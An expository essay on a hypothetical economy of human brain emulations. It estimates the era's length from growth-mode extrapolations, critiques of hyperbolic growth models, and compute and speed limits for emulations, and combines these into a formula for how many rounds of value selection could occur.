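# How many rounds of selection an economy of brain emulations could run before it ended

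## What is being counted, and why it matters for values

A brain emulation, or *em*, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one scanned human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has made one, but since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have tried to work out what an economy run by ems would be like. Most of their conclusions follow from the fact that computers can copy software exactly and that faster computers run it faster. The economist Robin Hanson expects such an economy to last only one or two calendar years before something else replaces it, though many of its workers would experience millennia in that time.

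It is an open question how competition would affect those workers' motives in the time available. Employers and lenders would pay for many copies of some minds and few of others, so the motives of the most-copied minds would become more common. The size of the effect depends on how many times this cycle could repeat before the economy ended, and on how many repetitions it would take to bring workers' values close to whatever competition favours.

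### Copies and clocks

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. For the same reason, an emulation would inherit all of a person's motives, including those that nobody had thought to record or test, and so would every copy of it.

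Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives the usual recipe for making a brain emulation: freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices at high resolution, use software to map the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and run the map on a powerful computer with models of how the basic elements behave. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. Both papers use "upload" for what later writers call an "em." The recipe is still far from practical for people. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and as of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons.

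Once one em exists, a second costs little to make. A machine reads the first em's complete state and writes it to new hardware while the first keeps running. The two minds start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy has the original's memories and training, so it can start work at once. Humans reproduce much more slowly. Bostrom estimates that a couple can have about one child per year, and that the child takes about 15 years to reach reproductive age.

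The other difference is speed. An em's thinking is a computation, so faster hardware makes it think faster. *Objective time* is time on an ordinary clock, and *subjective time* is time as an em experiences it. The *speed-up* is the number of subjective years an em lives in one objective year. A kilo-em, for example, has a speed-up of 1,000. An era could therefore be short in objective time but long in subjective time. Hanson notes that to a kilo-em the physical world would seem slow, the Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take so long to arrive, and interest on savings would seem to build up slowly, unless fast ems also made wealth grow faster and so raised interest rates.

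### Why copying would make selection strong again

The central claim of Hanson's 1994 essay is that fast, cheap replication would once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history. By values he means all preferences, desires and moral convictions. He thinks selection has recently fallen behind, because a few centuries of industrial growth amount to only about a dozen human generations, and the world has changed too much in that time for inherited values to keep up. Bostrom describes the same condition as an evolutionary disequilibrium. For example, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any man wants to.

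Hanson argues that selection would return through the labour market. Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more lawyers like her should exist. She might agree if the copy could expect to earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to start life in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has fallen to her minimum. Plenty of ems would refuse, but a few who accept are enough to push the wage for contract law towards the lowest that any one capable lawyer will take, provided that they are too many to conspire to keep wages up. Many of the other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of the em who accepts that wage.

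The values of the average contract lawyer are now very different, although no individual lawyer's values have changed. Hanson expects this first sorting to go quickly, because it draws only on differences that already exist among the people who have been scanned. The dominant values would soon be those of the few early ems most willing to work for little. He then expects a slower phase, limited by how fast a person's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He also lists ways to speed up the process. Lenders with foresight would seek out the most pliable candidates instead of waiting for competition to select them, and someone might try crude methods of modification, the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning them from the same saved starting point until one worked. He does not advocate such experiments.

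Hanson predicts that over many generations, by which he means "times copied", selection would favour whatever values bring a lineage of copies the greatest long-run wealth with which to buy more copies. Ems who were reluctant to make copies would dwindle. Ems who made copies just for company would be numerous for a while but would also lose out in the end. Leisure would survive to the extent that it paid for itself. Hanson does not say how many generations count as "many".

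Bostrom worries about where the same process could end. In one of his two scenarios, ems find that they can buy arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions from specialised modules more cheaply than they can supply them, and those who outsource the most outcompete the rest. The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings. His other scenario keeps consciousness but loses nearly everything that people do for its own sake, such as humour, friendship, sport and art, because the fittest way of life is non-stop drudgery. He does not predict either outcome, but the scenarios are enough for the paper's stated aim, which is to undermine confidence that evolution left to itself must lead somewhere good. He remarks that the "long run" over which less competitive groups lose out "may actually be quite short" when reproduction is as fast as it would be for ems, but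 he does not say how short, which is the question here.

### Equilibrium values

*Equilibrium values* are the mix of motives that further selection would leave unchanged if conditions stayed the same. Hanson cites a precise precedent in economics, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Ingemar Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which presents a steady-growth model where population size depends on people's choices. In its equilibrium, every agent has the preferences that maximize biological fitness under the resource limits, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. These preferences differ predictably between environments, so no single set of equilibrium values holds for all times and places.

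A change in how minds reproduce can also change which values selection favours. Hanson's mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences* (1997) compares two results on patience. Sexual reproduction in a stable population should on average favour people who discount the future by a factor of two per generation, which fits the fact that a child carries half of each parent's genes. According to work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, asexual reproduction favours investors who are as patient as possible, markedly averse to risk and as accurate as possible in their beliefs. Ems reproduce asexually, so if both results carry over, a population of newly scanned humans would start some way from equilibrium in its patience alone. However, neither result was derived for ems, and the post is a short summary of other people's models.

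A more concrete trait is willingness to have a copy ended after a short task. An em with an afternoon's work to do could split off a copy (later writers call it a *spur*), let it finish the job and then end it. Hanson discusses a similar case, in which a copy takes a gamble that will most likely fail and leave it unable to pay for its hardware. Many people would decline because they see this as death. Others would think it not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made. He expects selection to favor the second attitude.

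Suppose that only a small minority of the first ems accept that their copies can be ended. They can sell short bursts of work more cheaply than ems who insist that every copy must live on, their earnings pay for more copies, and the copies share the attitude. As the workforce approaches equilibrium, this group's share of it rises until another cycle of competition no longer changes it. The share need not reach 100 per cent, since some jobs may reward workers who remember everything, and ems who refuse to end copies could keep those jobs. The other ems would not have to die out either. Bostrom points out that a type can keep its numbers and still lose, in the sense that it makes up an ever smaller fraction of the whole.

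This trait is easy to select for, because some people probably have it already and an employer can quickly find out whether a given em does. Selection would take much longer to spread a motive that no scanned person has, or one that shows itself only over decades. Behaviour can also change before values do. Bostrom notes that groups who foresee defeat may give up their less competitive ways before anyone overtakes them. Similarly, an em might agree to end its copies because it needs the work, but still hate doing it. Such an economy could look close to equilibrium from outside after very little selection, so what ems do is weak evidence of how far their values have changed.

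Law could change which traits selection favours, and Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, disagree about how easily. James Hughes, a bioethicist, argued that societies already decide which traits pay, and could forbid anyone to work more than 50 hours a week or require every em to spend at least 30 per cent of its computing time on its own enrichment. Hanson replied that low wages and Darwinian selection would follow unless governments imposed population controls far harsher than China's at the time, including severe limits on the number of copies of any one em. He added that stronger rules would create stronger incentives to evade them. Bostrom, whose view falls between theirs, thinks that taxes and subsidies could make worthwhile lives competitive, but only under a single authority with no outside rivals, because otherwise places with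 such rules would lose ground to places without them. On all these views selection continues among whatever ems the law allows, and the dispute is over which values it would favour and how strongly.

### The selection round and the formula

A *selection round* is one cycle that meets three conditions: the minds differ, they face a test, and the more successful ones multiply in place of the others.

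The minds must differ in some way that copies inherit. The first ems would come from different people, and minds go on changing after they are copied as they learn, so there would be differences even if, as Bostrom says, checking each copy against its original could nearly eliminate copying errors. Next, there has to be a test whose result depends on the difference. The lawyer's customers provide one, and so does a lender who judges which em is likely to repay. Finally, minds that succeed in the test must be copied more than minds that fail. If a million copies of one lawyer are made in an afternoon to meet a rush of work, and nobody compares her with anyone else, no round of selection has taken place. Hanson's "times copied" is therefore too loose a unit for the count, because a lineage can be copied many times in a row without any selection.

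None of the works discussed here turns this into a number. The formula is simple enough to write down without them:

**rounds = (era length × speed-up) ÷ subjective length of one round**

*Era length* is the objective time from the start of an economy dominated by ems until a different kind of mind, economy or government displaces it. Multiplying it by the speed-up converts it into subjective time, so one objective year at a speed-up of 1,000 gives 1,000 subjective years. Dividing that by the subjective length of a round gives the number of successive rounds that fit in the era. A larger population can make each test more searching and offer it more variety, but it does not make successive rounds any faster.

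The third input hides the most difficulty, because the length of a round depends on which trait the test has to detect. Willingness to end a copy shows at once, while loyalty or good judgement may take a career to show. Some of the delay may also lie outside the minds altogether, in a factory that has to build hardware or a human customer who has to make a decision. Waiting of that kind does not shrink when ems run faster. If each round needs T subjective years of work by ems and W objective years of waiting, its subjective length is T + speed-up × W, and the formula becomes:

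**rounds = (era length × speed-up) ÷ (T + speed-up × W)**

Doubling the speed-up doubles the number of rounds if there is no waiting. If each round includes a wait of W, the number cannot exceed the era length divided by W, however fast the ems run.

The length of the era and the speed-up may also depend on each other. If the era ends once ems have done a certain amount of research, faster ems will end it sooner, and the shorter era will cancel out the gain from the speed-up. Combining the longest plausible era with the highest plausible speed-up is therefore a mistake without checking whether the two could occur together.

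A fourth quantity, the number of rounds needed to bring values close to equilibrium, is not in the formula and needs a separate estimate. It depends on how rare the favoured motives are at the start, how strongly each round favours them, and whether anyone has them at all.

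## Economic history: the forecast of an era of one or two years

Hanson's figure of one or two years comes largely from a pattern in the history of economic growth. He divides the past into *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly constant rate, and considers what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. The pattern affects the estimated number of selection rounds because it is used to estimate the era's length, which is the *economic doubling time* (the objective time total output takes to double) multiplied by the number of doublings in the era.

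### Growth modes since two million BC

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Nobody recorded output for most of that time. The economist Brad De Long had estimated it from population, because people who live close to subsistence produce roughly in proportion to their numbers. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest entries, which came from forty-year-old speculations in a single source, with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

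His simplest model is a sum of exponentials. Several kinds of growth go on at once, each at its own constant rate, and the faster ones start from such a low level that they make no visible difference for a long time. Eventually one of them overtakes the rest and sets the pace for the whole economy, until a still faster one overtakes it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the model has the odd implication that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to measure.

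A sum of four exponentials fits the series with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Three of them are easy to name: foraging, with a doubling time of 230,000 years, farming with 860 and industry with 15. The other one doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson could find no natural interpretation for it. He suspected that it was there only because a plain sum cannot reproduce a slow changeover, so he also tried a formula in which the speed of the changeover can vary:

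**C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)**

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. With a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. The larger a is, the more abruptly the new mode takes over, and as a approaches zero the changeover slows without limit. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming and foraging competing for the same land and labour, and to farming and industry helping each other. This version needs only three modes and has an average error of 1.7 per cent.

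| Growth mode | Starts to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry is so late because a mode is defined as starting to dominate when its contribution exceeds that of the older mode, and the changeover to industry was gradual. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he took this to be a stage on the way to doubling every 6.3 years.

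### From doubling times to the length of an era

Growth sped up by a similar factor at each change of mode. In the three-mode fit, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between foraging and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Hanson also compared foraging with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. The doubling time halved 7.3 times between that growth and foraging.

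His later book on the em economy rounds these figures off. Foragers doubled their economy every quarter of a million years, farmers every thousand years and industrial societies every fifteen. Each era saw seven to ten doublings, and each transition raised the growth rate by six to eight doublings. The next doubling time then follows from two divisions:

- 15 years ÷ 2⁸ = 15 years ÷ 256 ≈ 3 weeks
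- 15 years ÷ 2⁶ = 15 years ÷ 64 ≈ 12 weeks

Ten doublings at these rates take between seven months and about two years and four months. Hanson does not show this calculation, but his book reaches the same conclusion. He describes an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, and that could double ten times within a year or two and then be ready for another change of mode. For ten doublings to take one to two years, each must take five to ten weeks, which is well within the range of these rates. Elsewhere in the book he puts the em economy's doubling time at about a month or even less, so ten doublings would take about ten months or less. "A year or two" is therefore a round number towards the long end of his own growth estimates.

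The answer depends a good deal on which fitted curve the doubling time comes from. The doubling times in the last two rows of the table below are Hanson's, but the multiplication by seven and by ten is not.

| Basis of the extrapolation | Next doubling time | Seven doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years, halved six to eight times | 3 to 12 weeks | 5 to 20 months | 7 to 28 months |
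| Three-mode fit | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 9 to 16 weeks | 13 to 23 weeks |
| Sum of four exponentials | 0.05 to 4 years | 4 months to 28 years | 6 months to 40 years |

Hanson preferred the three-mode fit, which gives an era of a few months. The long upper end in the last row comes from the unexplained 58-year mode, which splits the rise of industry into two small steps. If the next step were the size of the smaller one, the economy would double only every four years.

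Hanson suggests that an era ends after a given number of doublings because a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Foragers, for example, may have needed dense and reliable food supplies before they could settle down and farm. If each mode has to multiply the economy by some hundreds before the next becomes possible, eras will contain similar numbers of doublings however fast they run. The growth series gives no evidence about which mode would follow ems, though artificial minds of a different design are an obvious candidate.

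The transition to the new growth mode could take longer than the mode itself lasts. In an example by Hanson, growth first speeds up noticeably in 2041, to 6 per cent above its earlier rate, and the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. His book also allows roughly five years for the transition. Ems would presumably be working and competing for part of that time, so some selection could happen before the era proper begins.

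### How many people an era holds

Hanson's book also notes that a broadly similar number of people have lived in each era. About 20 billion humans have been born since 1750, between 50 and 100 billion in the farming era before that, and a similar number of humans and near-humans in the preceding million years or so.

Counting the people who lived in an era adds little independent evidence about when it will end, because the count depends only weakly on the era's length. In a population that grows exponentially with a constant birth rate, half of all births up to any moment fall within the last doubling time. An era of five doublings would therefore hold almost as many people as an era of ten, if both had the same final population and doubling time. The count mostly reflects how large the population was at the end and how slowly it was growing.

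This pattern can give almost any answer when applied to ems. Suppose ten billion kilo-ems each live for a subjective century, which takes about five calendar weeks. That makes 100 billion lives a year, which agrees well with Hanson's estimate. But he allows for trillions of ems, and a trillion would pass the total for any earlier era in their first generation. If every short-lived spur counted as a person, the era would reach the limit even sooner. A third pattern in the same book conflicts with this one. Typical communities have grown from bands of 20 to 50 people to villages of 500 to 2,000 and then to cities of up to 10 million, each roughly the square of the one before, so the next might hold about a trillion. One such city would contain more people than Hanson counts in any past era. The two patterns cannot both continue unless "person" means something different in each.

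### How much weight three eras can bear

The series contains three growth modes and so two transitions. Including brain growth adds a third transition, but Hanson says that it is not directly comparable, because a bigger brain does not obviously mean a bigger economy.

The oldest of the three modes rests on very little evidence. Growth from ten thousand people in two million BC to half a million in 750,000 BC implies a doubling about every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly the forager doubling time in the fitted curve, so in effect two rough population guesses determine it. The genetic work behind those guesses found only that one "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, a much weaker claim than that growth was steady. Hanson has since conceded, in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras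 is "pretty poor".

Hanson tested the curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the doubling time of industry almost right (6.4 years against 6.3 in the full series) but put the arrival of the industrial mode at 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. The test is mild, however, because industrial growth was already well under way by 1900. It shows that the method can extend an existing mode, but the em forecast depends on predicting one that has not begun.

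A harder test is to imagine someone in 1700 applying the same reasoning. The farming economy doubled every 909 years, and in the two earlier steps the doubling time had halved 7.3 and 7.9 times, so they would have forecast an industrial economy that doubled every four to six years. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The forecast would have been three to five times too fast, but still far closer than anything a sensible person in 1700 would have believed. With an error of the same size, an em era forecast to last one year would last three to five.

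The slowdown in growth since 2000 also counts against the three-mode fit in particular. Under that fit, growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. The forecasts of a doubling in about two weeks depend on that 6.3-year figure, so the first row of the table above, which starts from 15 years, is the safer guide.

The other half of the estimate, the number of doublings per era, has already produced wrong dates once. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 under Hanson's preferred model. Counting only each mode's doublings while it dominates moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. If the next era ran for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, it would last between eleven months and nearly four years at the doubling times in the first row.

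Hanson has varied both his statement of the result and his confidence in it. In a June 1998 mailing-list announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Two years later he called the paper's suggestions "fantastic", adding that similar predictions before earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. In the final abstract of the December 2000 revision, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but he accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

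Growth within a mode may also not be exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by the same amount each year, not the same percentage. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take 1,023 times as long as the first, compared with ten times as long under exponential growth. The finding concerns productivity, however, and may not apply to the em economy, which Hanson expects to grow mainly by adding workers.

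Most of these objections are compatible with a weaker claim, that one or two years is a plausible value within a range from a few months to a few decades. Hanson points out that even a "slow" new mode, with a doubling time of two years and twenty doublings, would last only forty years. At a speed-up of 1,000, the range becomes a few centuries to tens of thousands of subjective years.

### Constant acceleration instead of modes

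Other economists read the same history as one continuous acceleration. On this view the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

**growth rate = s × yᴮ**

where y is total output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger and output becomes infinite at a finite date, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. In De Long's series, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes it, growth rates do rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

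The best-known modern version is Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, in which B is about 1. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from world product since 10,000 BC. His model adds random shocks at every moment, so explosive growth is not guaranteed, but the fitted model makes it almost certain, with a median date of 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest and could either expand enormously or collapse, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. Such curves have a poor record when taken literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

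Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve and found that it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent. That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a series of three exponentials has many more adjustable parameters. Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's (2020) review of the evidence, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the exponentials ought to fit better for that reason alone. He also thinks they fit terribly after 1500, when the data are best.

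Under hyperbolic growth, the em era would have no plateau. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, about 1.46, so each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. If an em economy doubled in a month, ten doublings at a constant growth rate would take ten months. On the hyperbolic path they would take about three months, and infinitely many more would fit into the next two or three days. Some physical limit would have to stop the process long before that. The em era would then be an arbitrary stretch of a rising curve, and its length would depend on where the limits lie and when a better kind of mind appears. Values would also be less likely to reach equilibrium, because conditions would keep changing faster.

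If Hanson's modes continued, each faster than the last, they would also end in a singularity, as Roodman observes. If the em economy gave way to one a hundred times faster, the new era would last only days. The two readings differ more on what happens within an era than on whether the em economy would be brief.

Garfinkel doubts that the evidence can support either. He reviewed the available estimates of premodern growth, including archaeological series that use radiocarbon dates to track population, and found most of them extremely unreliable. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long hyperbolic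 trend.

Much of the disagreement depends on the estimate of world population in AD 1. Christiano calculates that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the preceding ten thousand years. That is implausible, so growth must have sped up during the farming era, and farming was not a single mode of steady growth. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth, which is quite believable. Christiano accepts that the estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

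Garfinkel calls Hanson's series of exponentials the "neatest alternative" to the hyperbolic model. But the alternative he finds most likely is that growth in each past era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on how fast that kind of society could grow. Such a history would still allow a new kind of society with a much higher ceiling. It would give no reason to expect a steady doubling time, or seven to ten doublings before the next change, and the forecast of one or two years depends on both.

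### A reason for growth to speed up again

Neither fitted curve explains why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. Another Open Philanthropy report, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), offers an explanation that also applies to ems. In Roodman's data, the world growth rate first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Income per person in the richest countries has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. Davidson traces the change to the demographic transition of about 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop in which more output led to more people.

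He argues that AI systems able to replace human workers would restore it, since output could then buy more workers directly. The argument applies at least as well to ems, which can be copied. This reason to expect faster growth does not depend on three data points, but it supports continued acceleration better than a new constant rate.

Davidson considers much slower growth than Hanson does. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, and judges it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. At 30 per cent the economy doubles every 2.6 years, so ten doublings take 26 years. An economy that doubles every month, by contrast, grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with an em era that lasts for decades.

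Davidson also takes seriously the obstacles that a few tasks nobody can automate might hold everything else back and that new ideas are getting harder to find. In the survey of economists he cites, every respondent thought average annual growth in income per person up to 2100 was 90 per cent likely to be below 5 per cent, although the survey did not prompt them to consider mechanisms such as advanced AI. He considers stagnation highly plausible too.

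His mechanism does not determine the doubling time. If ems supply the labour, that time depends on how quickly an economy can build more computers and power plants for them, and on how fast the factories that make those things can copy themselves.

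## Engineering: how fast minds could run and the economy could double

Engineering affects the number of selection rounds in two ways. Computers limit how fast emulations can run, and factories limit how fast the economy can double, which largely determines how long the era lasts in objective time.

### How much computing one mind needs

An emulation moves a brain forward in small steps. At each step a computer works out the new state of every part from its old state and the signals that reach it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, argue that this takes only a database of the parts and the local rules by which they change. The workload at human speed is then a simple product:

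**operations per second = number of parts × operations per update × updates per simulated second**

Engineers measure computing power in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, depending on the level of detail. A spiking model treats each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. An electrophysiological model follows the electric currents through the membranes of a neuron's branches, and a metabolome model also tracks the chemicals inside the cell. According to AI Impacts (2015), the workshop's participants thought these three levels the most plausible.

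| Level of detail | FLOPS at human speed | FLOPS at a speed-up of 1,000 | Clusters of 10²⁰ FLOPS needed for one kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 10 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 100,000 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 100 million |

Only the first column of figures comes from the roadmap, and the rest are calculated by multiplication. A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOPS has about the same theoretical peak, at low numerical precision, as the first Colossus, which the company xAI built from 100,000 AI chips.

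The roadmap also projected when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the spiking model. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the dates as 2019 on the supercomputer trend and 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was far too optimistic. The supercomputer El Capitan passed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2024, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at about $600 million.

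They estimate the computing power needed for two examples instead of trying to narrow the roadmap's range, because nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs. One example uses the simplest spiking neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets its connections strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Either way, running a human brain at human speed would take a very large cluster, but no more than one in the class of Colossus. Neither example includes the lasting changes in connections that store long-term memories, so an em built this way might manage a spur's afternoon of work but could not be trained for a career.

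Most of the computation goes to simulating synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and somewhere between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. Simulations commonly update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, which requires at least 10¹⁸ synapse updates per simulated second. Nearly all of these updates are unnecessary, because cortical neurons at rest typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the total by a factor of a hundred or more, but few brain simulators work this way yet.

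The level of detail an emulation needs probably affects when the em economy starts more than what happens in it. Ems will replace human workers only when the hardware to run one rents for less than a human wage, so a more demanding emulation would mostly delay the start until computing is cheaper. It could also lower ems' top speed, because a mind that needs more hardware takes up more space and its signals have to travel further.

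### What has run so far

Several groups have simulated networks the size of a human brain, mainly to test the hardware. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/65 to 1/119 of real time. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum on a Japanese supercomputer at 1/578 of real time. Lu's model would have to run at least 65,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times real time. Its connections came from brain scans that cannot show individual neurons, so it did not reproduce any one person's mind.

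The most complete attempts at brain emulation involve the fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated body, which walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result than headlines such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The model uses the simplest kind of spiking neuron and largely omits learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, steer controllers that engineers had already trained to walk like a fly.

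In June 2026 researchers published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including its links to the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The map should help later models, but it is a wiring diagram, not a working simulation. Nobody has yet built an emulation that learns as the original animal did, and employers would need that ability most from an em.

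### Making a mind run faster

At a speed-up of 1,000, a simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish in 100 nanoseconds. In that time a one-gigahertz chip ticks 100 times and light travels 30 metres, so a kilo-em looks demanding but possible with familiar electronics. At a speed-up of a million, the same step has to finish in a tenth of a tick, and light travels only three centimetres. Longer steps would help, and distant parts of the brain do not have to exchange signals at every step, because nerve impulses take several milliseconds to travel between them. But at that speed-up, five milliseconds shrinks to five nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 metres, so all the hardware of a mega-em would have to fit into a space about that size.

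Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one current graphics processor could do the arithmetic to simulate a mouse brain, but storing the brain's state takes one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has at most 288 gigabytes. Over the past two decades, about every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates a thousandfold gain takes about 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory and 41 for links. Those trends describe general-purpose hardware, but companies would have strong reasons to design chips for ems. Some experimental systems already imitate the brain's layout, such as Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

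### Why a subjective year costs about the same at any speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he put the upper limit at ten million times human speed.

The assumption is reasonable because neurons are slow and numerous, so one processor can simulate many of them in turn. To run the same mind twice as fast, an engineer can use twice as many processors and give each one half as many neurons. The em then rents twice the hardware for half the time, so a subjective year costs the same as before. This works until every neuron or synapse has its own circuit. At the other extreme, a very slow em must still store its whole state, so storage eventually dominates its costs.

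Energy use need not change the relation. Hanson expects ems to use reversible hardware, which wastes less energy per operation the more slowly it runs. Suppose that, for each operation, hardware rental costs r/f and energy and cooling cost e × f, where f is the clock rate. The total cost is lowest when these two costs are equal, which is why he expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. The cheapest clock rate is the same for every em, so a faster em uses more circuits rather than a higher clock rate.

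Speed therefore creates no extra labour. A thousand subjective years of one em cost as much as one year each from a thousand ems, so Hanson thinks that fast ems alone should not speed up economic growth much. This makes it safer to multiply the era length by the speed-up if the era ends after a certain amount of growth. If it ends after a long chain of discoveries instead, speed matters, because one fast em can build each result on the last, while a thousand ems working in parallel cannot.

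### Why most workers would run near 1,000

If a subjective year costs the same at any speed, cost does not determine how fast most ems run. Hanson gives two main reasons to expect a typical speed of about 1,000 times human speed. A slower em's job would change before its career ended, and a faster em could not meet everyone in its city.

The limit on meetings is a matter of signal delay. Ems can meet in virtual reality without moving, as long as replies arrive within their reaction time. Human reaction time is at best about a tenth of a second, and a reply has to cover the distance twice, so the greatest comfortable distance is:

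**distance = speed of light × 0.1 seconds ÷ (2 × speed-up) = 15,000 km ÷ speed-up**

Hanson does not state this formula in the talk, but it reproduces his figures. An em with a speed-up of 16 can meet others within about 1,000 kilometres, and one with a speed-up of 256 within about 60 kilometres. The limit is 15 kilometres for a kilo-em, which covers most of a large city, and 15 metres for a mega-em.

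How long a career can last depends on how fast the economy changes. If output doubles every month, the economy doubles about every 16 subjective months for a worker running at 16 times human speed, and much of that worker's training soon goes out of date. For a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, the economy doubles once in 83 subjective years, which is most of the century-long career that Hanson imagines.

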